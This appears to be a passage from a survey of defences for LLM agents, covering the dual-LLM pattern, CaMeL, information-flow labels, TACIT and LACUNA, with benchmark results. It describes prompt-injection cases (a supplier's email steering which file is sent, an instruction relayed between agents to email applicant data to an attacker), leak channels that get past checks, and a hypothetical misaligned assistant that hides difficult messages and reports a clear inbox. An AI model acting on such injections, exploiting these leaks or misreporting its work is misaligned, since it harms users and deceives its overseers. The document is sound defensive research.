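| Mistakes | Unreliable program | Nobody | The weakness lasts, but a given mistake may not recur | No, though people may miss it | Using outputs unchecked |
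| Steering | Confused deputy | An outsider | Usually not, unless the text gets into stored memory or documents | If the outsider's text tells it to | Error rates from ordinary testing |
| Own ends | Trojan horse, confinement problem | The model | Yes, through its weights | Yes | Keeping outsiders' text away from the model |
| Joint action | Covert channels, Byzantine faults | Several instances, perhaps without communicating | Yes, through shared weights, messages or files | Yes, and one instance may cover for another | Checking each instance separately, or with another copy |

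Error rates stop being a good guide once an outsider can keep trying until a message works.

How long an attack lasts depends on where its text ends up. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's survey of attacks on agents lists ordinary prompt attacks as lasting for a session, but attacks on an agent's memory as persisting in that memory. Poisoned documents can also remain in the index that an agent searches. Starting a new session and deleting the stored text would therefore remove most steering, but it would not remove a goal in the model's weights, because every new session uses the same weights.

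A check outside the model is more reliable. Checking each message against a list of approved recipients will stop one addressed to a stranger whether the cause is a mistake, a prompt injection or a misaligned model, as long as the assistant can't edit the list. With several instances, the engineer also has to consider their combined permissions. If one assistant is allowed to read client files and another to write to strangers, together they could send client files to a stranger even though each passes its own check.

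### Early warnings about untrusted output

By mid-2023, security specialists were telling developers to distrust models, mostly because outsiders could steer them. That June, the consultant GTKlondike published a threat model, *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, on the website of AI Village, a community of AI security specialists. Its trust boundaries separate the model from the outside world, from the functions it can call, and from private data. The boundary with the outside world works in both directions, so the model's output is untrusted as well as the user's input. GTKlondike's reason is that "users and external sources could convince the LLM to modify its output".

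GTKlondike comes close to making the model a principal by recommending that developers treat its access to data like a typical user's, with the usual checks on identity and permissions. But GTKlondike doesn't extend the threat model to a model that misbehaves unprompted, and leaves invented facts off the list of vulnerabilities, treating them as a known limitation to plan around.

NCC Group compares a language model to an overenthusiastic, overconfident intern. In its example, a manager sends the intern to collect a payment from a malicious company, which talks the intern into embezzling money. Training might make this less likely, but NCC Group says the only sure way to prevent it is to keep the intern away from the money. A comptroller should handle the transfers and check the intern's requests.

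A model may be distrusted because, like a gullible but honest intern, it can be misled by what it reads. NCC Group says engineers should regard any model that reads an attacker's text as that attacker's agent. NCC Group's Brauchler (2025) turned this into a rule in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, presented at the Black Hat security conference. He said a model should be trusted exactly as much as the least trusted input it receives. He also suggested an exercise in which the analyst replaces every model in the system with a threat actor and looks at what changes. This would also cover misaligned models, but he added that the analyst could be more precise by replacing only the models that receive untrusted data.

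Most of the attacks that Brauchler (2024) lists in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* begin with someone outside the model, but NCC Group's work includes some exceptions. The oil plant's fallback is meant for models that fail without an attacker. Brauchler also considers a factory where a "malfunctioning or malicious model" fails to stop dangerous machinery.

This view has limits when a model reads only trusted text. By Brauchler's rule, a model that takes input only from the developer deserves the developer's level of trust, and NCC Group would let such a model call sensitive functions. The dual-LLM designs that grew out of similar reasoning depend on giving a model this access. Restricting a model to trusted input protects it against steering but doesn't correct a goal it acquired in training. David C's rule about dropping privileges has the same gap, because it lets a model that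 has read nothing from a stranger keep all of its user's privileges.

### Does distrust imply malice?

Calling a model a threat actor can sound paranoid. A critic might say that a text predictor has no intentions, so the analysis treats software as if it were malicious.

The older cases show that security engineers can distrust a component without assuming malice. Hardy's compiler destroyed the billing records even though it had no intentions. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* lists software bugs and operators' mistakes alongside malicious attacks as causes of Byzantine faults. The "traitors" in the original problem stand for faulty components, and the design must work whatever those components do. In the Bell–LaPadula model, a program is likewise untrusted if the \*-property constrains it and trusted if it is exempt, regardless of what its author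 intended.

The analyst needs to know what the model could do, which depends on its permissions and abilities. The email assistant could send a client's invoices to a stranger if it can read the invoices, the send tool accepts any address, and it is able to attach a file. These conditions don't depend on whether the model wants anything. If the risk is unacceptable, the engineer can restrict the send tool without knowing what goes on inside the model.

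For a factory that uses an AI model, Brauchler recommends separate checks for conditions that engineers already know to be dangerous, with a failsafe that stops the machines if the model doesn't. He recommends these without asking whether the model would ever let someone die. He adds that the factory can classify the model as a threat actor and still use it to spot dangers that the fixed checks would miss.

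### Where the objection still bites

No company can guard against everything a model could do, so engineers have to decide which dangers justify the expense. For that they need some idea of how likely each danger is, which depends partly on the model's inclinations.

GTKlondike accepts that data poisoning is possible, but left it off the list for want of a recent real-world example. By the same standard, a threat model from 2023 would probably have left out misalignment. The standard also favours threats that leave evidence. If an assistant quietly archives difficult messages, nobody will file an incident report unless somebody finds the messages.

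The experience of professional testers has a similar limitation. Drawing on attacks against dozens of AI applications, Brauchler says in *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* that most of the serious risks come from mistaken assumptions about how models interact with ordinary software, not from the model itself. This is good evidence about what outside attackers can achieve, but testers acting as outside attackers are less likely to discover what a model would do unprompted.

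Brauchler's 2024 article roughly estimates that models beyond the reach of attackers "may rarely return overt malicious responses". This is plausible but only partly reassuring, because it leaves out covert ones. If a model makes mistakes at random, 10,000 test emails handled without error are good evidence that it seldom errs. They are much weaker evidence against misalignment, because a misaligned model might behave well in tests and badly when nobody is likely to notice. To estimate how likely that is, the engineer has to form a view of the model's goals, which wasn't necessary when analysing what the model could do.

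Jordan's guide addresses the same difficulty with ordinary software. It says it is "wise to assume" that unevaluated software contains Trojan horses, but only in very high threat environments. Designers can work from this assumption without evidence against any particular program, but someone still has to judge that the environment is dangerous enough to justify it.

The probability that the model is misaligned matters more when a safeguard would take away something useful. Checking the email assistant's recipients against an approved list takes little effort, and is worth doing just to guard against mistakes and prompt injections. Forbidding the assistant to write to anyone outside the company would prevent more harm, but the user could no longer ask it to answer an outside accountant. Before accepting that restriction because the model might be misaligned, the user could reasonably ask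 how likely misalignment is.

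## How can one model read untrusted text while another acts?

Under Brauchler's rule, an assistant that has just read a stranger's email deserves no more trust than the stranger, so it shouldn't send anything on the user's behalf. That restriction would prevent it from answering email. Dual-LLM designs avoid this problem by having a model with no tools read the untrusted text, while a second model uses the tools without seeing that text.

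### Why not just mark the untrusted text?

A simpler design would keep one model and mark which parts of its input are untrusted. Every message to a model has a role, and OpenAI's model specification ranks the system prompt above the user's messages and gives tool results "no authority". A developer could therefore mark a stranger's text as untrusted by presenting it as a tool result, even if no tool produced it.

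Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, tested this idea on seven models. Each model judged answers, which were the untrusted text, in three tasks: marking maths answers right or wrong, scoring answers from 1 to 10, and picking the better of two answers. For each model, task and prompt layout, an automated search looked for a text that would win an undeserved favourable verdict. The search made the same number of attempts against every layout, and Gros and Gleave then tried the best texts on 60 new questions.

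Gros and Gleave expected the mock tool calls to help, but attacks succeeded more often with them in 29 of 60 comparisons and less often in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. On the maths task, the average attack success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 28% when everything was in one user message and 60% with a mock tool call. A warning in the system prompt not to trust the answer cut the rate to 2%, but combining warnings with the mock call gave a rate of 63%. Gros and Gleave speculate that models learn in training to treat tool results as a source of truth, because search results and program outputs usually are.

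The models in this experiment were judges rather than agents, and they ran at default settings. In a small follow-up test, letting GPT-5.4-mini reason for longer reduced the success rate with the mock call from 97% to 27%, and better training might reduce it further. But a mark in the prompt works only if the model follows it. A developer who can't rely on that has to enforce the separation in ordinary code outside the model.

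### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. The planner, or privileged LLM, sees only trusted text and decides which tools to call. The quarantined LLM reads untrusted text and cannot call any tools. Ordinary program code passes values between them.

Suppose the user types "Send Bob the document he asked for in his last email", where Bob works for an outside supplier.

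1. The planner reads the request and nothing else. It plans to fetch Bob's last email, find out which document he wants, fetch that document and send it to him.
2. The program fetches the email and gives it to the quarantined model, along with the planner's question: which document does the writer want?
3. The quarantined model answers "March price list". The program stores this answer under a label such as `name`. The planner can refer to the label in its plan but never sees the answer.
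4. The program fetches the file with the stored name and sends it to the address for Bob in the user's contacts.

If Bob's email also contains a line telling the assistant to delete every message in the mailbox, no messages are deleted. The quarantined model might try to follow the instruction but has no delete tool, and the planner, which may have one, never reads the line. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) discusses ten applications of patterns that constrain agents in similar ways, from simple operating-system assistants to agents that write software.

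However, the pattern protects only the plan. Bob can't add a step to it, but his email still determines what goes into the blanks. If he wants the salaries file, he can write an email that leads the quarantined model to answer "Salaries", and the program will follow the planner's steps but attach the wrong file. Willison acknowledged this flaw in April 2025, when he welcomed a system that addresses it.

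### How CaMeL checks the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced that system, CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and then adds to it.

CaMeL's planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of the Python language. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

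```
bob = find_contact("Bob")
email = get_last_email(sender=bob)
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document does this ask for?", email)
document = find_file(name)
send_email(recipient=bob, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. It also tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but they are records about data, unlike Hardy's permission tokens. When the interpreter computes one value from another, the new value inherits the old one's tags.

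| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| `bob` | The user's contacts | The user |
| `email` | Bob | The user and Bob |
| `name` | Bob, through the quarantined model | The user and Bob |
| `document` | The user's files, and Bob, whose email determined the choice | Those of the user and Bob who have access to the file |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. Suppose the policy for `send_email` requires that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment. Bob's address comes from the user's contacts, so it meets the first condition. If he is allowed to read the price list, the email goes out. If his message has led the quarantined model to answer "Salaries", the interpreter blocks the call because he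 isn't allowed to read that file.

The same policy can block a legitimate request. If nobody has recorded that Bob may read the price list, the interpreter won't send it to him, even though the user asked it to. Bob's email can also still determine which file he receives, but only from those he is allowed to read, which is a much smaller problem than a leaked salaries file.

### Information-flow tracking and noninterference

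CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow tracking, in which a system labels each piece of data, copies the labels to everything it computes from that data, and checks them wherever the data could do harm. The \*-property did something similar for whole programs and files. Labelling individual values is more precise, because one program can then handle both secret and public data without treating all of it as secret.

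In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) label data and destinations with sets that may contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. A value that depends on two others gets the union of their labels, so if a program uses an untrusted name to choose a secret document, the result is labelled {U, S}. Data with label *a* may flow to a destination with label *b* only if *a* ⊆ *b*. Untrusted text may therefore flow to a destination labelled {U}, but secret data may not.

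The property that such tracking aims for is noninterference. Take an observer who can see only data whose labels are subsets of *n*, and write *x* ~ₙ *y* if the inputs *x* and *y* look the same to that observer. A program *P* has noninterference if, for every *n*,

*x* ~ₙ *y* implies *P*(*x*) ~ₙ *P*(*y*).

If two inputs differ only in what the observer can't see, the outputs will look the same to the observer. For example, changing the secret salaries file never changes anything an outsider receives, and changing Bob's untrusted email never changes a value that the system labels as trusted. Mauri and Damiani use a similar comparison to define confidential training data, between two models whose data differ in one record.

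Language models complicate the definition because their outputs vary randomly, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of outputs rather than single outputs. They must also account for programs that don't finish, including those that a policy check stops, because an observer may learn something from getting no output. Their definition allows this leak but limits its size. If the program fails to finish with probability *d*₁ on one input and *d*₂ on the other, the statistical distance between the two sets of results (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) is at most (*d*₁ + *d*₂)/2. This limit is 0.03 for failure rates of 2% and 4%, but a system that blocks half its runs gets a much weaker assurance.

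Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. They gave a computer-checked proof that every LLMbda program satisfies their version of noninterference, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks in it.

The first leak comes from what a program doesn't do. A program might start with a public note reading "the balance is high" and change it only if the secret balance is low. CaMeL tags the note as secret if the program changes it. If the balance is high, the program leaves the note alone and CaMeL adds no tag, but the note still reveals that the balance is high. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s.

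The second leak is in the code CaMeL uses to retry after a failure, which runs outside the interpreter, so the tags don't cover it. Whether a policy check stopped an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit, and enough attempts could reveal the whole secret. Both leaks matter more if the planner can't be trusted, because a well-meaning planner would have little reason to write programs that exploit them.

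### What the separation and the checks cost

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attack goals in four settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel service. Testers plant the attacks in the data that the agent's tools return, then count how often the agent completes the user's task (its utility) and how often an attack succeeds.

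In the original tests, CaMeL was much more secure than defences that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request after it. Two injections still succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had tampered with. The other was arguably an artefact, because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word and the quotation matched text that the benchmark counts as a successful attack.

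Dividing the work reduces performance even without policy checks. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from another benchmark, the multi-agent AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. For example, when an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates, it returned data for nearby dates instead, and the plan continued unchanged. An ordinary agent could have noticed the mismatch and tried something else.

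Policy checks reduce task completion more. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. The checks roughly halved the number of runs it completed, from 32 to 18 of 48 with GPT-5.2 and from 34 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. The sample is small, and the 95% interval for the completion rate with the checks on is about 11% to 64%. But TypeGuard, a different system with similar policies, also fell from 15 to 8 of 21 Slack tasks when its developers turned the policies on. They explain that many of the tasks need data to flow in ways that no secure policy would permit. For instance, if the user asks an agent to pay a bill saved in a file, the payee comes from the file, which the policy treats as untrusted.

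The checks reduced utility and stopped very few attacks. With the checks off, 5 of 622 attacked runs succeeded, compared with none of 588 with them on. The benchmark probably understates the checks' value, though, because in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in the plan for the user's task. The dual-LLM split generally defeats those attacks without the checks. Someone attacking a real dual-LLM system would more likely target the data, which the split doesn't protect.

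Two of the five successes got past the split. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program that would call any tool the file specified. Nobody had attacked the planner, but its clever way of doing what the user asked gave the file's author control of the agent.

### Letting the planner make exceptions

With its checks on, Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL did with checks. The main difference is that Randori's planner can endorse data, that is, relabel an untrusted value as trusted. The planner must write each endorsement into the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, so untrusted text can't prompt one. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

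Endorsement can be fairly safe if there are few possible values. Suppose the quarantined model sorts an incoming email into one of eight categories and the planner endorses the category for use in the subject line of a reply. The sender can influence which category appears, but can't insert any other text. With *n* categories, the sender controls at most log₂ *n* bits, or three bits in this case.

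Endorsing free text is riskier. Attacks on Randori succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs, both involving the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. Labels can show that the text came from a file, but not whether the bill is genuine. The same kind of case had appeared in CaMeL's original tests.

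### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's interpreter checks each tool call as the plan reaches it, so it may block a plan that has already partly run. Because the plan is a program, another program can examine it before it runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, converts the plan into a diagram of every state it could pass through and uses a model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams for violations of a rule. If the checker finds a violation, CaMeLoT sends the planner an example of how the plan could go wrong, with a request to repair it.

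The rules use temporal logic, which describes the order of events. **AG** means "at every point on every path" and **AF** means "at some point on every path". A rule for Bob's document would be

**AG**(send_email ⇒ recipient_trusted).

CaMeLoT fully reproduced 22 of the 28 CaMeL security policies that Nikolaou and colleagues tried to copy. The rest depended on facts that aren't available until the plan runs. One such fact is the list of people with access to a file, so the interpreter still has to check whether Bob may read the attachment. The two systems agreed on 81 of AgentDojo's 97 attack-free tasks. Both allowed 42 plans that did what the user wanted and 22 that didn't, and both blocked 17.

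Temporal rules can also require something to happen, which CaMeL's policies can't naturally express. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, including one that the agent must eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. They then wrote seven unsafe plans, each breaking a rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result reflects a difference in scope rather than quality.

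### When one agent gives instructions to another

NCC Group's warning that untrusted text stays untrusted when a second model reads it applies to CaMeL too. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had its quarantined model summarise the result, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

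The first two agents followed their plans because their planners never read the database's contents. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its instruction to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole instruction as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The attack succeeded even though every agent followed a plan based on text it treated as trusted.

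Peters-Gill and colleagues show that any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted tool is exposed to this problem if agents can include tool output in their requests to each other. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of values that it can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags when they move between agents.

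To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each configuration. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate ranged from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. They caution that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attackers in larger trials have succeeded against every leading model tested. On the industrial tasks, average utility was only 3.2 points lower with multi-CaMeL than with separate CaMeLs.

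Multi-CaMeL guarantees less than noninterference. An untrusted value can't add a step to the plan, but it can determine which planned branches the agents take. Multi-CaMeL also inherits CaMeL's difficulty with tags on branches that a program doesn't take.

### When a refusal leaks information

Noninterference is too strict for some useful assistants. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that answers anyone's meeting requests with the user's free times. Its replies depend on the user's private calendar, so it violates noninterference even when it works as intended.

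Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is relatively secure if any two secrets an attacker can tell apart by using it could also be told apart by using the reference agent. By this definition, the injection "send your calendar" adds no leak, because the attacker could have learned the same information by asking for a meeting, but an injection that extracts a password reset code does.

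This definition can be too permissive. Suppose the reference agent confirms whether a guess at a secret is right. For any two possible secrets, some guess would distinguish them, so the definition also accepts an injection that reveals the whole secret at once. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out.

Dongol used computer-checked proofs to work out which of 25 small example agents are secure. A dual-LLM agent without tags can leak the user's private notes, because the quarantined model can copy them into an answer that the plan then sends. With tags like CaMeL's, the agent is secure whatever the quarantined model does, although in this example the checks also block the legitimate reply.

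The result for the tagged agent holds only if the attacker can't see the requests that the checks refuse. Suppose the quarantined model receives a list of the user's files to work out which one Bob means, and his email leads it to choose "Redundancies April". The interpreter blocks the attachment. But if the assistant then tells Bob it can't send "Redundancies April", he learns about the redundancies anyway. An error message or a public log could reveal the name too.

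Information can also escape through a choice between harmless messages. If the plan sends Bob "yes" or "no" depending on the quarantined model's answer, neither word is secret and both pass the tag check, but the choice can reveal something private. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent this by making values also inherit tags from the conditions that control them. Dongol leaves the analysis of that mode to future work.

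A blunter safeguard is to withdraw tools as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted, much as David C recommends dropping privileges. Under this rule, the assistant couldn't send Bob anything after reading his email. Dongol proves that the rule makes every plan relatively secure, as long as the agent permanently loses every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the model's timing doesn't depend on secrets, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

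### What would still constrain a misaligned planner?

These designs trust the planner, whereas Trident trusts none of its models. Dongol states that the guarantee does not cover an untrusted planner. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner guards against the text steering it, but not against a goal the planner learned in training. In every agent they tested, Peters-Gill and colleagues used the same model as planner and quarantined model, so any such goal would be present in both.

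Some of the safeguards would still work against a misaligned planner. Garby and colleagues point out that even a fully compromised model can use only the library's tools in its plans, and that those tools check labels before doing anything sensitive. This protection holds as long as the plan contains no endorsements and the developer has labelled the data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

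| Part of the design | Would it constrain a misaligned planner? |
|---|---|
| The planner reads only trusted text | No. Its goals don't come from the text. |
| The quarantined model has no tools | No, though it limits the harm if the quarantined model is misaligned. |
| The interpreter runs restricted code and makes the tool calls | Yes. The planner can act only through the tools that the interpreter offers. |
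| Source tags | Very little. CaMeLoT, for example, treats anything the planner writes into the plan itself as trusted. |
| Reader tags | Yes, apart from leaks such as those through branches and refusals. |
| Endorsement | No. It gives the planner a way to relax the checks on untrusted data, although in LLMbda it can't make secret data public. |
| Checks on the plan before it runs | Yes, but only for rules that somebody has written. |

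The reader tags would stop a planner from deliberately sending Bob the salaries file, because they depend on who has access to the file and not on why the planner chose to send it. They wouldn't stop the planner from writing a false price into a message to Bob. A false price isn't secret, and the source tags would count it as trusted because the planner wrote it.

The assistant that archives difficult messages and reports a clear inbox would also pass CaMeL's checks if the policies covered only where data comes from and who may read it. A temporal rule could catch it, such as one requiring that every message containing a question eventually gets a reply or appears on the user's screen. But somebody would have to think of that rule first, and the planner could satisfy it with a reply that doesn't answer the question.

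## What can be guaranteed if the planning model is distrusted too?

CaMeL's reader tags don't depend on the planner behaving well. Some newer designs try to base every guarantee on checks of this kind. They allow for the main model to be Byzantine, meaning that it may behave arbitrarily or maliciously.

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues built the main example, TACIT, at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and describe it in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). An agent using TACIT submits short programs in the Scala programming language instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks each program before any of it runs.

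### What TACIT trusts

TACIT's guarantees depend on these components:

- the Scala compiler, including the extra checks described below
- a library of functions, which is the only route from the agent's programs to files, the network and other software
- the runtime, which executes the programs that the compiler accepts
- optionally, a second language model that runs locally and processes secret text.

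Everything else is untrusted: the main model (usually a cloud service), the agent's setup, every program the agent submits, and all outside content, such as web pages and tool outputs. Odersky and colleagues assume that the main model may cooperate fully with an attacker.

TACIT nearly reverses the dual-LLM pattern, because it treats the planning model as untrusted. Its local model has no tools, like a quarantined model, but the engineer has to trust it not to leak the secrets it reads.

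A sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, would not be enough to prevent leaks. A coding agent may have good reason to read a private file, and it has to contact the cloud service that runs its model. A sandbox that permits both would not stop the agent from sending the file's contents to the service.

### Tokens the compiler can follow

In TACIT, a permission token is an ordinary value in a program. As in Hardy's remedy, a program can write to a file only if it holds the token for that file, and it can get tokens only from the library.

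TACIT adds a way to tell, before a program runs, which tokens each part of it could use. A compiler already gives every value a type, which describes what kind of thing it is, such as a number or a function that turns text into a number. An extension of Scala called capture checking adds tokens to that description. Suppose `f` is the token for a file. A function that takes some text and writes it to the file has the type

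`String ->{f} Unit`

where `String` is the text that goes in, `Unit` means that no result comes out, and the braces list the tokens the function may use. A function that only counts the characters has the type `String -> Int`, with no braces, because it needs no tokens. Functions like this are pure. They compute a result and have no other effect. The list in the braces may include tokens the function never uses, but it cannot leave out one that it does.

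Secret data arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent's programs cannot take them out. A program can instead pass a function to the wrapper's `map` operation, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result. `map` accepts only pure functions, so the code that handles the secret cannot send it anywhere.

Tokens also expire. When a program asks for access to a folder, it receives a token that works only inside one block of code. In one test, an agent tried to return a list of files from such a block for later use. The compiler rejected the program because each entry in the list carried the folder's token.

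Ordinary Scala has features that would defeat all this, such as type casts, which can stop the compiler from tracking a token. Scala's *Safe Mode* documentation describes a restricted version of the language that omits these features and is intended for unreviewed code. TACIT compiles everything the agent writes in this mode.

### Comparing two secret contracts

Odersky and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to compare some classified contracts and summarise what has changed. None of the text may reach other tools or the main model's later prompts. With two contracts, the agent's program might look like this:

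```
val summary = requestFileSystem("/contracts") {
  val before = readClassified("secret/v1.txt")
  val after = readClassified("secret/v2.txt")
  val changes = before.aggregate(after).map((x, y) => diff(x, y))
  chat("What has changed?", changes)
}
println(summary)
```

The program opens the contracts folder and reads two files, which arrive wrapped. `aggregate` puts both texts in one wrapper, and `map` runs the comparison tool `diff` on them. The compiler allows this because `diff` is pure. `chat` then sends the wrapped differences to the local model and wraps its answer.

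The last line prints the summary. TACIT sends whatever the program prints to both the user's screen and the main model, but the main model receives only `Classified(****)` in place of the summary. If the user then asks how long the summary is, the main model can write `summary.map(_.length)` and print the result, and again only the user sees the number.

Now suppose the main model wants to read the differences itself and adds this line inside the block:

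```
changes.map(text => println(text))
```

Here `text` is the plain text from inside the wrapper. Printing requires an output token, so the function passed to `map` has the type `String ->{io} Unit`, but `map` requires a function with no tokens. The compiler reports a type mismatch and none of the program runs, whether the model wrote the line by mistake, because of a prompt injection or to steal the contracts. Agents wrote similar code in the experiments, including a program that tried to print a GitHub key.

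The main model never reads the contracts, so a line hidden in one cannot steer it. The hidden line could still distort the local model's summary.

CaMeL tags data while a program runs, whereas TACIT checks the code beforehand. This removes the leak through an unchanged note that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, because TACIT requires any code that depends on a secret to be a pure function, which cannot change a note elsewhere in the program. TACIT's main model can also change its approach after seeing the results of steps that involve no secrets, which CaMeL's planner cannot do.

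### Leaks prevented and tasks completed

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project with a folder of secrets, including login keys and internal documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections and added 11 malicious requests from the user, for a total of 131 trials. Six of the malicious requests relied on deception, such as a user claiming to be an administrator in an emergency. They ran each trial twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them in plain text.

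| Model | Secrets | Trials without a leak | Ordinary tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 131 of 131 | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain | 129 of 131 | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 131 of 131 | 90.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain | 120 of 131 | 88.3% |

The wrapper therefore prevented two leaks with Sonnet and 11 with MiniMax. Without it, MiniMax leaked secrets in 8 of the 11 malicious requests, so the user's safety depended heavily on which model was used. Sonnet's lower completion rate with plain text may be an artefact, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

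A test of 131 trials cannot cover everything a hostile model might write, so the claim that TACIT works for any model rests on the type system. The core of capture checking has computer-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet extended them to show that safe mode's guarantees hold.

TACIT was also tested on AgentDojo with two other models, and only one of roughly 1,900 attacks succeeded. That was the same arguable case, involving quoted hotel reviews, as in CaMeL's tests. The share of tasks completed varied a lot. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%.

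The AgentDojo result is weaker evidence about a misaligned model than it looks. In the tools written for this test, functions such as `sendMoney` and `sendEmail` take no token, so there is no apparent reason for the compiler to keep them out of `map`. The agent's instructions also cover when side effects inside `map` take place. The attacks probably failed because the agent never read the injected text, and keeping that text from a misaligned model would not restrain it.

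Writing Scala did not make the agents noticeably worse at their work. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more tasks when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the usual way. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gain to clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages. But the airline and shop tools don't require tokens, so these results mostly show the effect of typed code, not of the restrictions. On 300 real software issues, where the agent needed tokens, MiniMax resolved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it.

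### LACUNA: from honest mistakes to an adversary

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system by several of the same researchers, starts from the milder assumption that the model is well-intentioned but an unreliable programmer.

In LACUNA, a developer writes an ordinary program and leaves gaps for the model to fill, for example:

```
val total: Double = agent("add up the March invoices")
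```

When the program reaches this line, the model writes code for the gap. The compiler checks that the code produces a number and uses only names available at that point. If the check fails, the model gets the error messages and tries again.

The compiler accepts or rejects the code for a gap as a whole. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model should subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance. It writes one line that subtracts correctly and another that returns a sentence instead of a number. LACUNA rejects both lines, so the balance is still 100 when the model tries again. A system that detected the error only at run time would already have subtracted the 50, and a second attempt could subtract it again.

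To extend the guarantee to a hostile model, the developer turns on capture checking. The tokens available at a gap then determine what the model's code is permitted to do there. If the developer supplies a token for reading a file but none for the network, the code can read the file but cannot send it. Code could still bypass the type system by inspecting the running program or launching an outside process, since neither requires a token. Safe mode blocks both, and Zhao and colleagues say that without it developers should treat the code like any other untrusted code.

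LACUNA also makes the wrapper more flexible. In TACIT, the main model must write the function for `map` before anyone has looked at the secret. In LACUNA, that function can contain a gap, which a trusted local model fills with code after seeing the secret. The compiler still requires the new code to be pure.

On AgentDojo, 8 of 1,898 attacks succeeded against LACUNA, seven of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhao and colleagues consider this consistent with their stated limitation that LACUNA does not stop an attacker who gets the model to misuse a token the task needs.

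LACUNA was also less useful than ordinary tool calling. On 392 customer service tasks, an agent using DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% without. Zhao and colleagues call this "on par", but a 14-point gap seems too large for that description. On one set of telecoms tasks, the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote such poor Scala that the compiler rejected 89% of its code. The agent made little progress on those tasks, although the guarantee still held.

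### A proved boundary and a measured defence

TACIT and LACUNA control what a model's code can do, but not what the model writes in prose. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) treats actions and text separately, supporting its claims about actions with a proof and its claims about text with measurements.

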